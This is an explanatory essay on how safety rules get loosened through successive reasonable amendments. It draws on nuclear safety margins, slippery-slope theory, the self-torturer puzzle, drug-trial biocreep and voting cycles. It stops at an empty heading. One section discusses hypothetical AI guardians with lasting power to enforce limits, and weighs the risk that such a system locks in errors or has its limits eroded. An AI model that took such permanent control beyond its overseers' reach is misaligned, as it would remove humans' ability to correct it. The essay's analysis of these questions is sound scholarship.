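# How Safety Rules Are Loosened Through Small, Reasonable Amendments, and Whether Reviewing Their Combined Effect Can Prevent It

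## What does it mean for a safety rule to be loosened step by step?

A safety rule is a limit that an authority puts on an activity because the activity is likely to do serious harm past some point. Examples include speed limits, temperature limits for nuclear fuel, treaties that ban whole classes of weapons, and the conditions under which some AI companies promise to hold back a model. Authorities eventually revise most of these rules, and they often loosen them a little at a time, with a decent reason each time. After enough revisions, a rule can permit what its drafters wrote it to prevent, even though no single change looked reckless. One possible remedy is cumulative-effect review, in which a reviewer judges each proposed change together with all the earlier ones, against the original rule.

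### The margin

The safety margin of a rule is the distance between what the rule allows and the point at which serious harm becomes likely. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls the term "fuzzy" and notes that people use it for more than one distance. For example, the metal cladding around reactor fuel fails if it gets too hot. Regulators set a maximum temperature low enough that failure below it is very unlikely, and operators show by calculation that the cladding would stay under that maximum even in a bad accident. One margin is the distance from the calculated temperature to the legal limit. Another is the distance from the legal limit to the temperature at which the cladding fails, and this is the margin the rule itself provides.

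An operator can go right up to a limit without changing the rule, but only the rule-maker can allow operation beyond it, by amending the rule. An amendment is a change made through the rule's own procedure for change. A driver who does 70 km/h in a 50 zone breaches the rule, whereas a council that votes to make it a 70 zone amends it. Police can catch the driver, but they have no role in the council's vote.

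Part of any safety margin is there to cover ignorance, so its size depends on how much people know as well as on the distance to the limit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), the final report of the same project, includes a Korean simulation of a small coolant leak at a real plant, Kori unit 3, before and after a 4.5 percent increase in power. The peak temperature of the cladding averaged 886 kelvin before the increase and 933 after, against a limit of 1,477, so the distance to the limit shrank by about 8 percent. The simulated temperatures also spread out more widely, and the margin measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) fell by half, from about 196 to about 99. Both numbers are huge, and neither is a reason to call the plant dangerous. But the same modest change reduced the margin far more when measured in standard deviations than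 in degrees, and even the count in standard deviations covers only the uncertainties that the analysts included in the model.

### Why a lasting rule needs a way to change

If safety margins exist partly to cover ignorance, learning more can justify a smaller margin. Early reactor calculations used pessimistic assumptions because engineers did not understand the physics well. Later methods use realistic estimates and state the uncertainty. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, this lets analysts remove conservatism that no longer serves a purpose. A regulator who relaxes a limit for this reason may not have removed any protection that was needed.

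Mistakes in the first version of a rule can also make it too weak, so regulators need to be able to amend it. Regulators initially tested reactor designs against a short list of well-defined accidents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, did not match any accident on that list, and safety analysts had to start considering long chains of smaller failures as well.

The burden a rule imposes can also change. A ban on lorries crossing an old bridge causes a town little trouble while another bridge is open, but much more if that bridge closes. If the town has no lawful way to amend the ban, lorry drivers will probably start to ignore it, leaving the old bridge less protected than it would have been under a sensible amendment.

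### What the change is compared with

Suppose a council sets a limit of 50 km/h on a road through a village and later raises it by 5 km/h at a time. At each vote, the councillors can compare the proposed limit with the current one or with the original 50 km/h. The current limit is a moving baseline because it changes with each amendment, and the original is a fixed baseline.

| New limit | Rise over the previous limit | Rise over the original limit | Energy of a car at the limit, relative to 50 km/h |
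|---|---|---|---|
| 55 km/h | 10% | 10% | 1.21 times |
| 60 km/h | 9% | 20% | 1.44 times |
| 65 km/h | 8% | 30% | 1.69 times |
| 70 km/h | 8% | 40% | 1.96 times |
| 75 km/h | 7% | 50% | 2.25 times |
| 80 km/h | 7% | 60% | 2.56 times |

When a speed limit rises from 50 to 80 km/h in steps of 5, each increase is small compared with the previous limit, and the percentage increase shrinks each time. But a car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the last step adds almost 50% more energy than the first. A councillor who compares 80 only with 75 can conclude in good faith that it isn't much worse. Someone who had proposed going from 50 to 80 in one vote would have had to defend a crash energy two and a half times as high.

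A fixed baseline can also be wrong. The original limit of 50 may have been a guess, or a bypass may since have emptied the road, so 50 should not be treated as correct just because it came first. Comparing each proposal with 50 is still useful because it shows the people voting the whole change, and they may reasonably decide that 80 is right.

### Slopes, slices and drift

At least three different processes could have led to the six votes that raised the road's limit from 50 to 80, and they call for different responses. The voting record doesn't show which process it was.

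In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A that you might like materially raises the probability that other people will bring about a decision B that you oppose. On the village road, the first rise might attract commuters who used to take the motorway, who would then press for the next one.

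Under this definition, A only has to make it more likely that other people will choose B, and B need not be a larger version of A. Volokh's main example is gun registration and gun confiscation. Registration takes no guns, and it is easy to draw a clear line between the two policies. But a government with a list of owners can confiscate guns far more cheaply than one without, and this is only one of several mechanisms he identifies. He advises anyone worried about a slippery slope to ask whether others are likely to draw the line, not just whether they could. Similarly, a change can make a safety rule easier to loosen later without altering its current limit. If a council lets its roads department set speed limits, or stops measuring speeds, the limit is still 50 but the next increase becomes easier.

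Claims of this kind are hard to prove because B might have happened without A. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a blog series in which Volokh reissued the article, warns of the opposite mistake. Once B is law, people tend to assume that strong social forces made it inevitable, when an earlier decision may have been decisive. Volokh also concedes that slopes would be rare if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had simple, consistent preferences, because a B that is unpopular today would then stay unpopular after A. He adds that some A's make B less likely, and that fear of the slope also does harm, since swing voters may block a good A only to avoid B.

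In salami tactics, someone deliberately divides a large change into steps too small for anyone to resist. For example, a haulage association might want a speed limit of 80 km/h from the start, know the council would refuse, and ask for 55. The tactic works if each rise is too small to be worth a fight, even if the first rise changes no one's mind about the second. A slippery slope can happen without a planner, and the people who supported its first step may be horrified by where it ends.

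Drift is the gradual movement of an organisation towards its safety limits without anyone intending it, as at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One step need not cause the next. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the clearest description in engineering. Operators raise a plant's power, extend its life and burn its fuel for longer. The combined effect of such changes can exceed the sum of their separate effects, and can reduce the plant's original margins while the plant still meets every regulatory requirement. In that case the plant moves towards a fixed limit, but rule-makers can also drift and move the limit itself.

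Real cases mix these processes. A lobbyist can take advantage of an organisation that was already drifting, and a planned first slice can start a slope that continues after the planner has stopped pushing. A fourth possibility is that nothing went wrong. If the council raised the limit once after the bypass opened, again after it built a crash barrier, and again after it moved the school crossing, the road may be as safe at 80 as it was at 50. A long run of loosening amendments is a reason to review their combined effect, but it proves little by itself.

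### When failure comes only once

If the council raises the limit on the village road too far, collisions increase, residents complain, and the council puts the limit back to 60. People are seriously harmed before then, but the village survives and can learn from the mistake. This kind of correction works only when failures are frequent enough to notice and small enough to recover from.

Many of the most important rules meet neither condition. The Kori analysts estimate the frequency of a large coolant break at about 5 in a million per year, or once in about 200,000 years of operation. No operator will learn from experience whether the margin for that accident is wide enough, so engineers have to calculate it. With engineered pandemics, or weapons that could bring down a civilisation, the first failure may leave nobody able to amend the rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe in Forethought's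 *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that many groups would agree that some catastrophes must not happen even once.

For such a rule, a moving baseline is much worse than it is on the road. A reviewer who compares each step with the last one relies, perhaps without noticing, on being able to step back if the total turns out too large, and here that is impossible. The rule also has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, so small yearly risks add up. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about an 18 percent chance of happening over two centuries. If a series of amendments doubles the yearly chance to 2 in 1,000, which still looks tiny at any one meeting, the chance over the same period rises to about 33 percent.

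### The AI guardian and its dilemma

If human institutions tend to loosen such rules, one response is to hand enforcement to a system that will not loosen them. An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system with lasting power to enforce limits on dangerous technology. The best-known version is in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel assumes that technology will keep advancing whatever anyone prefers, and that smaller and less capable groups will be able to do ever greater damage with it. He also expects humans to be less and less able to keep watch. He therefore imagines a system about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and control over a large force of robots. It would delay the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines far smarter than humans transform the world, until people know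 how to make it go well.

Goertzel wants the arrangement to be temporary. The system would have a strong inhibition against modifying its own goals and an order to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary. In a journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allows for a guardian that would prevent the Singularity forever. He thinks a guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly. According to *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagree because they think building a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

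The Forethought paper argues that such an arrangement could last, though it does not predict that anyone will create one. With artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human), an institution could preserve a detailed set of goals without error and pursue them for millions of years. One such goal might be enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction. To keep the AI systems' values from changing, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard case arose and ask it for a ruling. The original system would then serve as a fixed baseline for later decisions. The paper is less confident about this safeguard than about the claim that the goals could be stored.

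The original judgment may have been wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a small-scale example in "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between two parties indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. New facts may also show that the goals people gave a powerful AI were flawed from the start, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats as especially likely if the AI itself changes how people live. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the risk of malice, since the technique that locks in a good principle would lock in a bad one equally well. Goertzel raises the objection against himself, asking what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw shortly after the guardian takes over and nobody can reverse the decision. His whole reply is "Oops", but elsewhere in the article he says more seriously that the guardian would carry some risk, that people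 should get a feel for it before giving it much power, and that it should be compared with the alternatives.

So perhaps the guardian should accept changes. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct its goals. But people who can correct its goals can also change them for the worse. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns in its impact statement that people could update an AI to serve private interests instead of the general good, so much depends on who may make updates and what kind they may make. Well-meaning overseers could also loosen the guardian's limits by granting one reasonable exception after another, until the danger the guardian was there to prevent comes back.

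If a guardian's rules can never change, its makers' errors become permanent, but if they can change, they may be loosened step by step like the village speed limit. Goertzel's design tries to avoid both outcomes. His guardian is inhibited from changing its goals, but it is also instructed to stay open to suggestions that it is misinterpreting them. This helps with honest mistakes in the wording, but the limits could also shift without any amendment if a series of thoughtful people each persuaded the guardian to accept a slightly more generous reading. The guardian would also be reluctant to do anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose. That presumably means the majority at the time, and people who have grown up with the last relaxation may well object when the guardian refuses the next one.

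The Forethought paper suggests, more generally, an institution that changes only through a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect it from thieves, accidents and random error. But the village raised its limit from 50 to 80 by voting, so a guardian that obeyed each vote would enforce 80 as reliably as it had enforced 50.

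## How can every step be reasonable and the whole sequence not be?

Small increases in the chance of a catastrophe accumulate, as the increases in the village speed limit did, and their combined effect is sometimes much larger than the sum of the separate estimates.

### A tenth more risk each time

Suppose a rule governs how laboratories handle a virus that could start a pandemic. Under the original rule, the chance of a catastrophic escape is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent over a century. From time to time the authority amends the rule, and each amendment raises the yearly chance by a tenth, so the first takes it from 10 to 11 in 100,000.

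| Amendments so far | Yearly chance | Compared with the original rule | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | the same | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 9,100 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 3,900 | 2.6 times | 2.6% |
| 25 | 1 in 920 | 10.8 times | 10.3% |
| 50 | 1 in 85 | 117 times | 69% |

The increases compound. Each amendment raises the risk by a tenth of its current level, which earlier amendments have already increased, so the risk doubles about every seven amendments. The 25th amendment alone adds almost as much yearly risk as the original rule allowed. Its supporters can still accurately describe it as a 10% increase, as they could the first.

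If the authority let each amendment add at most a tenth of the original risk, rather than a tenth of the current risk, 25 amendments could multiply the risk by at most 3.5 instead of 10.8. The fixed baseline slows the growth in this case but doesn't stop it. To stop it, the authority would need a ceiling on total risk, which is the idea behind a risk budget.

A real authority would have much less precise numbers than these, and two careful estimates of the yearly chance could easily differ by a factor of ten. That uncertainty would hide a change of a tenth, and most of the combined effect of 25 such changes. An analyst who estimated the risk afresh at the end might be unable to distinguish it from the risk at the beginning.

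### Safeguards that cover for each other

Many rules require several safeguards, so that one still works if another fails. The effect of loosening one depends on how reliable the others are. Suppose the laboratory filters the air it releases and then passes it through an incinerator, and after a spill each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the virus gets past both in 1 spill out of 10,000.

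Someone proposes a cheaper filter that fails 1 time in 10. The chance of an escape would become 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, an increase of 0.0009. Someone else proposes running the incinerator at a lower temperature, so that it also fails 1 time in 10. On its own, this proposal would also add 0.0009, so the two estimates sum to 0.0018. But if the authority accepts both proposals, the chance of an escape becomes 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. That is an increase of 0.0099, five and a half times the sum of the estimates.

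To see where the rest comes from, call the original failure chances a and b, and the increases x and y. The total increase is

(a + x)(b + y) − ab = bx + ay + xy

Each of the two separate reviews found one of the first two terms, which are 0.0009 each. Neither found the last term, 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081, because it exists only when both safeguards are weaker. In this example, it makes up more than four-fifths of the total.

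The second reviewer can avoid the mistake if she knows that the laboratory already has the cheaper filter. She then finds that the incinerator proposal raises the chance from 0.001 to 0.01, an increase of 0.009. If she works from the original safety documents, which still describe the good filter, she finds an increase of only 0.0009. A fixed baseline should therefore be used to compare the whole loosened arrangement with the whole original one, not to judge each change as if everything else were still in its original state.

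Safeguards can also lose their independence while each still works about as well as before. Suppose the laboratory puts the filter and the incinerator on one power supply, which fails in 1 spill out of 1,000, disabling both. Each safeguard still fails about 1 time in 100, but the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. A reviewer who checked the safeguards one at a time would see almost no change.

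### A threshold that nobody can see

Harm can increase suddenly. An old bridge may carry every load up to a certain weight and collapse under one tonne more, and the council may not know that weight. Suppose the breaking point is equally likely to be any whole number of tonnes from 1 to 100. The council raises the permitted load one tonne at a time, starting from zero, and a lorry carrying the new maximum crosses after each increase.

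The first rise has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing the bridge down. If the bridge is still standing after 50 rises, the breaking point must be one of the 50 remaining weights, so the next rise has a 1 in 50 chance. After 90 safe rises the chance is 1 in 10. Each rise is more dangerous than the one before, even though the councillors have seen a longer run of safe crossings.

In this series, 99 steps do no harm and one does all of it, so a councillor who predicts at every vote that the rise will be harmless will be right 99 times. Kagan (2011) describes a similar problem in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does. For the bridge, the expected cost of each rise is the chance that it causes a collapse multiplied by the cost of a collapse. If a collapse would cost £20 million, the first rise costs £200,000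 on average, although it will probably cost nothing. A council that counts that cost as zero is already making a mistake at the first vote.

### The self-torturer

The councillors in the bridge example can be accused of gambling. *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, by the philosopher Quinn (1990), describes a case with no gamble. A person wears a device that constantly passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Once a week she may turn the dial up by one setting in return for $10,000, but she may never turn it down. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, and a free trial every week lets her check this.

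Each week, then, she can get $10,000 for a change she can't feel, so refusing seems foolish. If she never refuses, she ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that she would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

Quinn blamed the standard theory of rational choice, which tells the self-torturer to take whichever of the two options she prefers every time. He thought she should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though she would prefer one more step when she got there. An authority considering an amendment can be in much the same position, because the benefit is definite and the added risk is too small to detect.

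Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reject Quinn's argument by denying that neighbouring settings are really the same. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain this reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. During a trial period, the person tries the settings in different orders and describes each with a phrase such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Afterwards she is told how often she gave each description to each setting. She describes the lowest and highest settings very differently, so the counts must differ between some neighbouring settings. She might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent.

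She would never notice that difference in a single trial, but the record is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average. Each week she has to weigh a small extra pain against the money, and the richer she gets, the less another payment means to her. At some setting the money is no longer worth the extra pain. On this view she went too far because she treated a small loss as zero. *Paradox Lost*, a book on philosophical puzzles, similarly concludes in its chapter *The Self-Torturer* that a harm too small to detect can outweigh a benefit that anyone can detect.

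Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the person may care only about how she feels now, and a record of what she said on other occasions isn't a feeling. That may be fair for pain, but it matters little for safety, since people want the real risk to be low whether or not anyone notices it. Tenenbaum and Raffman also point out that the puzzle remains even if she can just barely feel each step, because most people would accept a large sum for one slight increase in pain. The experimenter can raise the payments to keep them tempting.

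Tenenbaum and Raffman's most relevant objection concerns smoking. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Many smokers think that one more cigarette is worth the risk but a lifetime of them is not. Counting descriptions of pain doesn't help here, because the next cigarette is no different from the last. They argue that the standard theory then permits a person with stable preferences either never to smoke or always to smoke. They find this hard to believe, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly sensible.

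Most rules against catastrophe are more like smoking than the dial, because each exemption adds a little risk and usually no felt harm. The "never or always" result is less absurd for these rules than for smokers. A smoker can stop after ten cigarettes without explaining why to anyone. But if an authority grants ten laboratories the same exemption and refuses the eleventh, the eleventh will ask what makes it different. The authority can answer that it had granted enough only if it had set a limit beforehand.

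Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No single afternoon of work is necessary for the book, but a writer who skips every afternoon won't finish it. They conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even if no single action in it is. The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living without much pain. She is rational if she stops at any setting that serves both acceptably, even though she would prefer the next setting if she compared only the two.

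Other philosophers dispute this. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks the puzzle may be an instance of the paradox of the heap, or sorites, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing all of them does. If so, the puzzle gives no reason to revise the theory of choice. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that going one step further always satisfies the person's preferences better, but argues that taking that step isn't always what the person ought to do. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds that the vague-projects solution and the solutions that rely on a plan are both incomplete.

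The dispute about plans is the useful part for people who write safety rules. Suppose the self-torturer planned to stop at 25 and stopped at 26 instead. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what was irrational about that, given that 26 is bearable and she is richer. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that once she has abandoned her plan, she has little reason to expect to keep another before she reaches the top of the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can stop later, because she fully controls the dial.

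An authority doesn't have that control. Its future members will decide later amendments under pressure from new applicants, and the present members can't make promises for them. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that a person should keep to the plan if the only alternative is sliding all the way. So Bratman's argument, though doubtful for one rational person with a dial, is much stronger for a committee. It also explains why a ceiling can be worth keeping even if its exact position is arbitrary. If 25 and 26 are both acceptable, the authority loses little by choosing 25, but it may lose a great deal by reopening the question every year.

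### Why the total ought to be right if every step is

A defender of the 25 laboratory amendments has a simple reply to all this. Let V0 be how good things are overall under the original rule, counting benefits as well as risks, and let V1 be how good they are after the first amendment, and so on. Then

V25 − V0 = (V1 − V0) + (V2 − V1) + … + (V25 − V24)

because everything in the middle cancels out. If every amendment made things better, every bracket is positive, and so is the total. One decision-maker who used a single consistent scale and weighed every step correctly can't end up worse off than at the start. The risk of a pandemic may be 10.8 times as high, but the benefits will have been worth it.

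This is right, and it explains why a long run of loosening amendments proves little by itself. It also bears on Tenenbaum and Raffman's claim that nothing guarantees the self-torturer will reach a step not worth taking before she reaches the point where she would give all the money back. If a single consistent scale measures everything she cares about, she must reach such a step before that point, because a total can't be negative if every part of it is positive. To keep their claim, they have to deny that one scale can capture what she cares about, and they do.

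But the reply also helps an investigator, because if the whole sequence made things worse, either at least one step did too or the steps were not all judged on the same scale. This can happen in several ways while everyone involved behaves sensibly.

**Misjudged margins.** Small errors in estimating risk do the most damage when they all lean the same way. Suppose the authority's staff treat any increase below 1 in 100,000 a year as zero. Twenty amendments that each add 0.9 in 100,000 would all pass as adding no risk, but together they would raise the yearly risk from 10 to 28 in 100,000. Some of the errors would cancel if the staff sometimes guessed too high and sometimes too low, but rounding down always understates the risk. Missing an interaction between safeguards, or counting the risk from a hidden threshold as zero, has the same effect.

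**A moving baseline.** Comparing each state with the previous one does no harm if the authority asks each time whether the new state is *better*, as the sum above shows. If B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. This reasoning fails if the authority asks whether the new state is *much worse*, because C may be much worse than A even if B is not much worse than A and C is not much worse than B. Authorities often ask the second question because they can answer it without estimating any benefits.

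An amendment can benefit the firm that requests it while the harm falls on others. Suppose a pandemic would cost £1 trillion, and the first amendment raises the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000. The amendment then costs £10 million a year on average, while the firm gains £5 million a year. Spread over 50 million people, the cost is 20 pence each, so the firm sends its lawyers to the hearing and no one else attends. Everyone has judged their own interests correctly, but the country is £5 million a year worse off.

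**Changing decision-makers.** Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a self-torturer with amnesia. He forgets every earlier step, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems rational each time he takes the money, yet he ends up in agony. A board with poor records and new members every four years is in a similar position, because it treats the risk it inherits as normal. Good records don't entirely solve the problem, because successive boards may also want different things. One board might relax inspections to save jobs, and the next might cut those jobs to save money but keep the relaxed inspections. Each board pursued its own aims consistently, but the first would never have voted for both relaxed inspections and fewer jobs.

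**Preferences that run in a circle.** The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before, and prefers the first setting to the last. If she could pay to go back to 0, she might go round for ever. A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three councillors have to choose between limits of 50, 60 and 70 km/h:

- Ana likes speed, so she prefers 70 to 60 and 60 to 50.
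- Ben prefers 60, and would rather have 50 than 70.
- Cora prefers 50, but would rather have 70 than 60, because at 70 the council would have to build a footbridge.

Ana and Ben vote to go from 50 to 60. Ana and Cora then vote to go from 60 to 70. Ben and Cora would vote to go straight back from 70 to 50, but a council that considers only the next small change never holds that vote.

### Drugs that are each nearly as good as the last

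Medicine has a well-studied version of the "not much worse" question. If doctors already have a drug that saves lives, they usually can't ethically test a new one against a placebo, because some patients would go without treatment. Instead they run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the existing one by no more than a margin they set beforehand. A slightly weaker drug can still be a good choice for patients if it is safer or easier to take.

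Small losses can compound if the new drug becomes the standard for the next trial. Suppose each drug keeps 90 percent of the benefit of the one before. Each loss is modest, but after ten generations patients get only about 35 percent of the original benefit. Researchers call this biocreep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* notes that heart specialists have the same worry about stents and artificial valves when makers test each generation only against the last.

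These trials also lack a safeguard that ordinary trials have. In an ordinary trial, sloppy work tends to hide a difference between two treatments, so a useless drug is unlikely to pass. A non-inferiority trial succeeds by finding no difference, so according to *Through the looking glass*, one that couldn't tell a working drug from a useless one may still give a positive result. Patients who switch treatments cause the same problem by making the two groups more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of patients cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

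*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) estimated how often biocreep would happen by simulating chains of 11 trials, 1,000 times for each combination of assumptions. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo. In each of the next ten, a new drug had to show that it kept at least half the benefit of the current standard. In most of the simulations, a new drug replaced the standard if it passed and had a higher estimated benefit. The study then counted the chains in which a harmful drug, or an ineffective one (little or no better than a placebo), was ever approved.

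If each drug worked equally well in every trial, biocreep was rare. Under the worst assumptions, 6 percent of the chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and under most assumptions fewer than 2 percent did. The standard drug changed several times in many chains, but it was about as likely to get better as to get worse, so a chain of comparisons didn't produce a steady decline by itself.

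The results were worse when conditions changed. In one set of simulations, the share of patients whom these drugs could help fell steadily from 95 percent in the first trial to 45 percent in the last. Up to 16.3 percent of the chains then approved an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9 percent approved a harmful one. Larger trials helped less than they had before. Each trial compared the new drug with a standard that no longer worked as well as its old results suggested.

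Everson-Stewart and Emerson also varied where the new drugs came from. In one version, developers drew them from a pool whose average quality never changed. In another, the baseline moved, because the average new drug was always slightly worse than the current standard. In one group of simulations, switching to the moving baseline raised the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug from 0 to 23 percent, and nearly 13 percent approved a harmful one. If the researchers also treated the standard's estimated benefit as exact, ignoring the uncertainty that builds up from one trial to the next, the share that approved an ineffective drug reached 44 percent.

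The moving baseline reduced biocreep when the new drugs varied so much in quality that some were far better than any before them. This was probably because the standard itself could improve. Loosening amendments rarely bring such improvements, since their purpose is to move the rule in one direction.

All of these figures come from a computer model. The evidence from practice is more limited but consistent with them. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the margins researchers choose don't prevent an average loss of benefit.

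The usual remedy is a fixed comparator, which means judging every new drug against the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends that researchers base the permitted loss at least partly on the first drug's placebo trials, rather than entirely on later comparisons between drugs. If the migraine specialists did this, they would see that a tenth-generation drug with 35 percent of the original benefit was much worse than the first, however close it came to the ninth.

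Everson-Stewart and Emerson didn't test a rule that every new drug must be compared with the first one, so their percentages can't show how much it would help, but some of their results suggest where it would fall short. Chains that ended with an ineffective drug tended to start with a trial that made the original drug look especially good, which gave every later drug an easier target. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, therefore wants the standard drug to have a large and precisely measured benefit, ideally from several good trials, and wants those measurements to be relevant to the patients in the new trial.

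That last condition is the hardest to check. A drug that worked well against an infection 20 years ago may work poorly now because the bacteria have changed, and a new drug that keeps 90 percent of the original's old benefit would then be better than the original is today. To find out how well the original still works, researchers would have to test it against a placebo again. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, has suggested that non-inferiority trials include a placebo group wherever possible. This often isn't possible when a proven drug saves lives, so doctors have to rely on the first trial, however old it is.

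## How does one amendment make the next more likely?

The yearly risk in the laboratory example would compound even if no amendment influenced the next. On a slippery slope, each decision also changes the conditions under which other people make the next one. Volokh describes several ways this can happen, with examples from guns, street cameras, drugs and schools. He did not study administrative decisions closely, and says only that much of his analysis may also apply to them. Agencies write many safety rules, so it matters whether each mechanism would work on officials as well as on voters.

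### Three votes on a virus

Suppose a country bans all work on a dangerous virus, and its voters are considering two looser rules. Under licensing, a handful of laboratories could study the virus, and an agency would approve each project. Under open work, any laboratory with a secure building could study it without approval. Forty percent of voters want the ban, 25 percent want licensing and 35 percent want open work. Voters who want the ban or open work have licensing as their second choice. Those who want licensing would rather keep the ban than have open work, mostly because the country doesn't have the many secure buildings and trained inspectors that open work would need.

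A proposal to go straight to open work therefore fails, but licensing passes. Over the next ten years, universities build secure laboratories and the agency trains inspectors. Open work is now cheap, and 20 of the 25 percent who wanted licensing switch to supporting open work.

| Proposal | Percent in favour | Percent against |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the ban with open work | 35 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| Replace the ban with licensing | 25 + 35 = 60 | 40 |
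| Replace licensing with open work, ten years later | 35 + 20 = 55 | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| Go back from open work to the ban | 40 + 5 = 45 | 35 + 20 = 55 |

Nobody in this example has changed their mind about how dangerous the virus is. The 20 percent objected to the cost of open work, and the country paid most of that cost while licensing was in force. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope. He advises people to ask what information, equipment, experience and legal power a decision would give the government, and what else these would make cheaper.

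Licensing could supply all four. The agency would have inspectors and a list of everyone trained to handle the virus. It would already have made and corrected its early mistakes, which removes a common reason for caution about a new scheme. The licensing law might also let the agency relax the conditions by itself.

In Volokh's own example, the second step passes because of voters who opposed the first. He imagines a proposal to put police cameras on street lamps. Forty-two percent of voters want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive, and 14 percent want cameras with neither. Another 18 percent think cameras cost too much, but would want to make full use of any the government had already bought. The remaining 26 percent oppose every proposal. The full system initially fails with 42 percent of the vote. Plain cameras pass with 56 percent, and then the full system passes with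 60 percent because the 18 percent now support it. The 14 percent who wanted plain cameras provided the deciding votes for the first step and ended up with the outcome they liked least.

### Halfway rules that many people dislike

The 18 percent in the camera example prefer both extremes to the middle, a pattern Volokh calls multi-peaked preferences. A person with single-peaked preferences has one favourite position and likes the others less the further they are from it. If enough people dislike the middle, whether because of cost or for some other reason, a halfway rule won't last.

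Some people dislike seeing a rule openly broken, even one they opposed. Volokh imagines voters who would rather keep marijuana legal but who, once it is banned, want the police to enforce the ban strictly, because they think people who see a law ignored lose respect for all laws. In his example, a change needs 55 percent of the vote. A strict ban gets only 50 percent at the start, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60 percent, and once it passes, strict enforcement also gets 60 percent.

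In that case the pressure is towards a stricter law, but with a safety rule it could be towards a stricter or a looser one. While the virus ban is in force, the police can treat any sample as illegal. Under licensing they have to find out which samples are licensed, so unlicensed work may become easier to hide. Voters who hate seeing the rule broken might then want the ban back, or they might prefer open work with honest records to licensing that nobody respects.

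Other people dislike a halfway rule because it seems unfair. If the agency licenses universities but not companies, some voters who would have preferred the ban will think that companies deserve the same treatment. Courts can have the same effect by requiring equal treatment. According to Volokh, an American legislature that bans picketing outside people's homes but exempts labour disputes will probably lose the whole ban, because the exemption makes the law restrict speech by its content, and judges presume that such laws are unconstitutional.

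A halfway rule may also be a burden to administer. Volokh describes a criminal procedure rule with an exception for especially serious crimes. Judges don't like to contradict a legislature that has called a crime serious, so they may apply the exception to more and more crimes. An agency that licensed virus research only for "urgent" medical needs would have similar trouble. Its staff would have to tell some doctors that their patients' disease was less urgent than others. They would also have to defend each refusal at a hearing, while nobody would challenge an approval.

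Rizzo and Whitman give the most extreme numbers in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. Their example, a circle of preferences like the three councillors', is about welfare and immigration, but it works equally well for laboratories. Suppose no private laboratory may handle the virus. Forty-nine percent of voters would allow private laboratories with state inspectors, but prefer the present rule to letting laboratories inspect themselves. Another 49 percent prefer the present rule, but if private laboratories are allowed, they would rather the laboratories inspect themselves than have taxpayers pay for inspectors. The last 2 percent want private laboratories that inspect themselves.

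A proposal to use private laboratories wins by 51 to 49. A proposal for self-inspection then wins by the same margin, with a different majority. Yet 98 percent of voters prefer the original rule to the final one. They could in principle vote to return to it, but Rizzo and Whitman point out that reversing a policy is often expensive. By then, a reversal would put buildings, contracts and jobs at risk.

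### What people conclude from the rule itself

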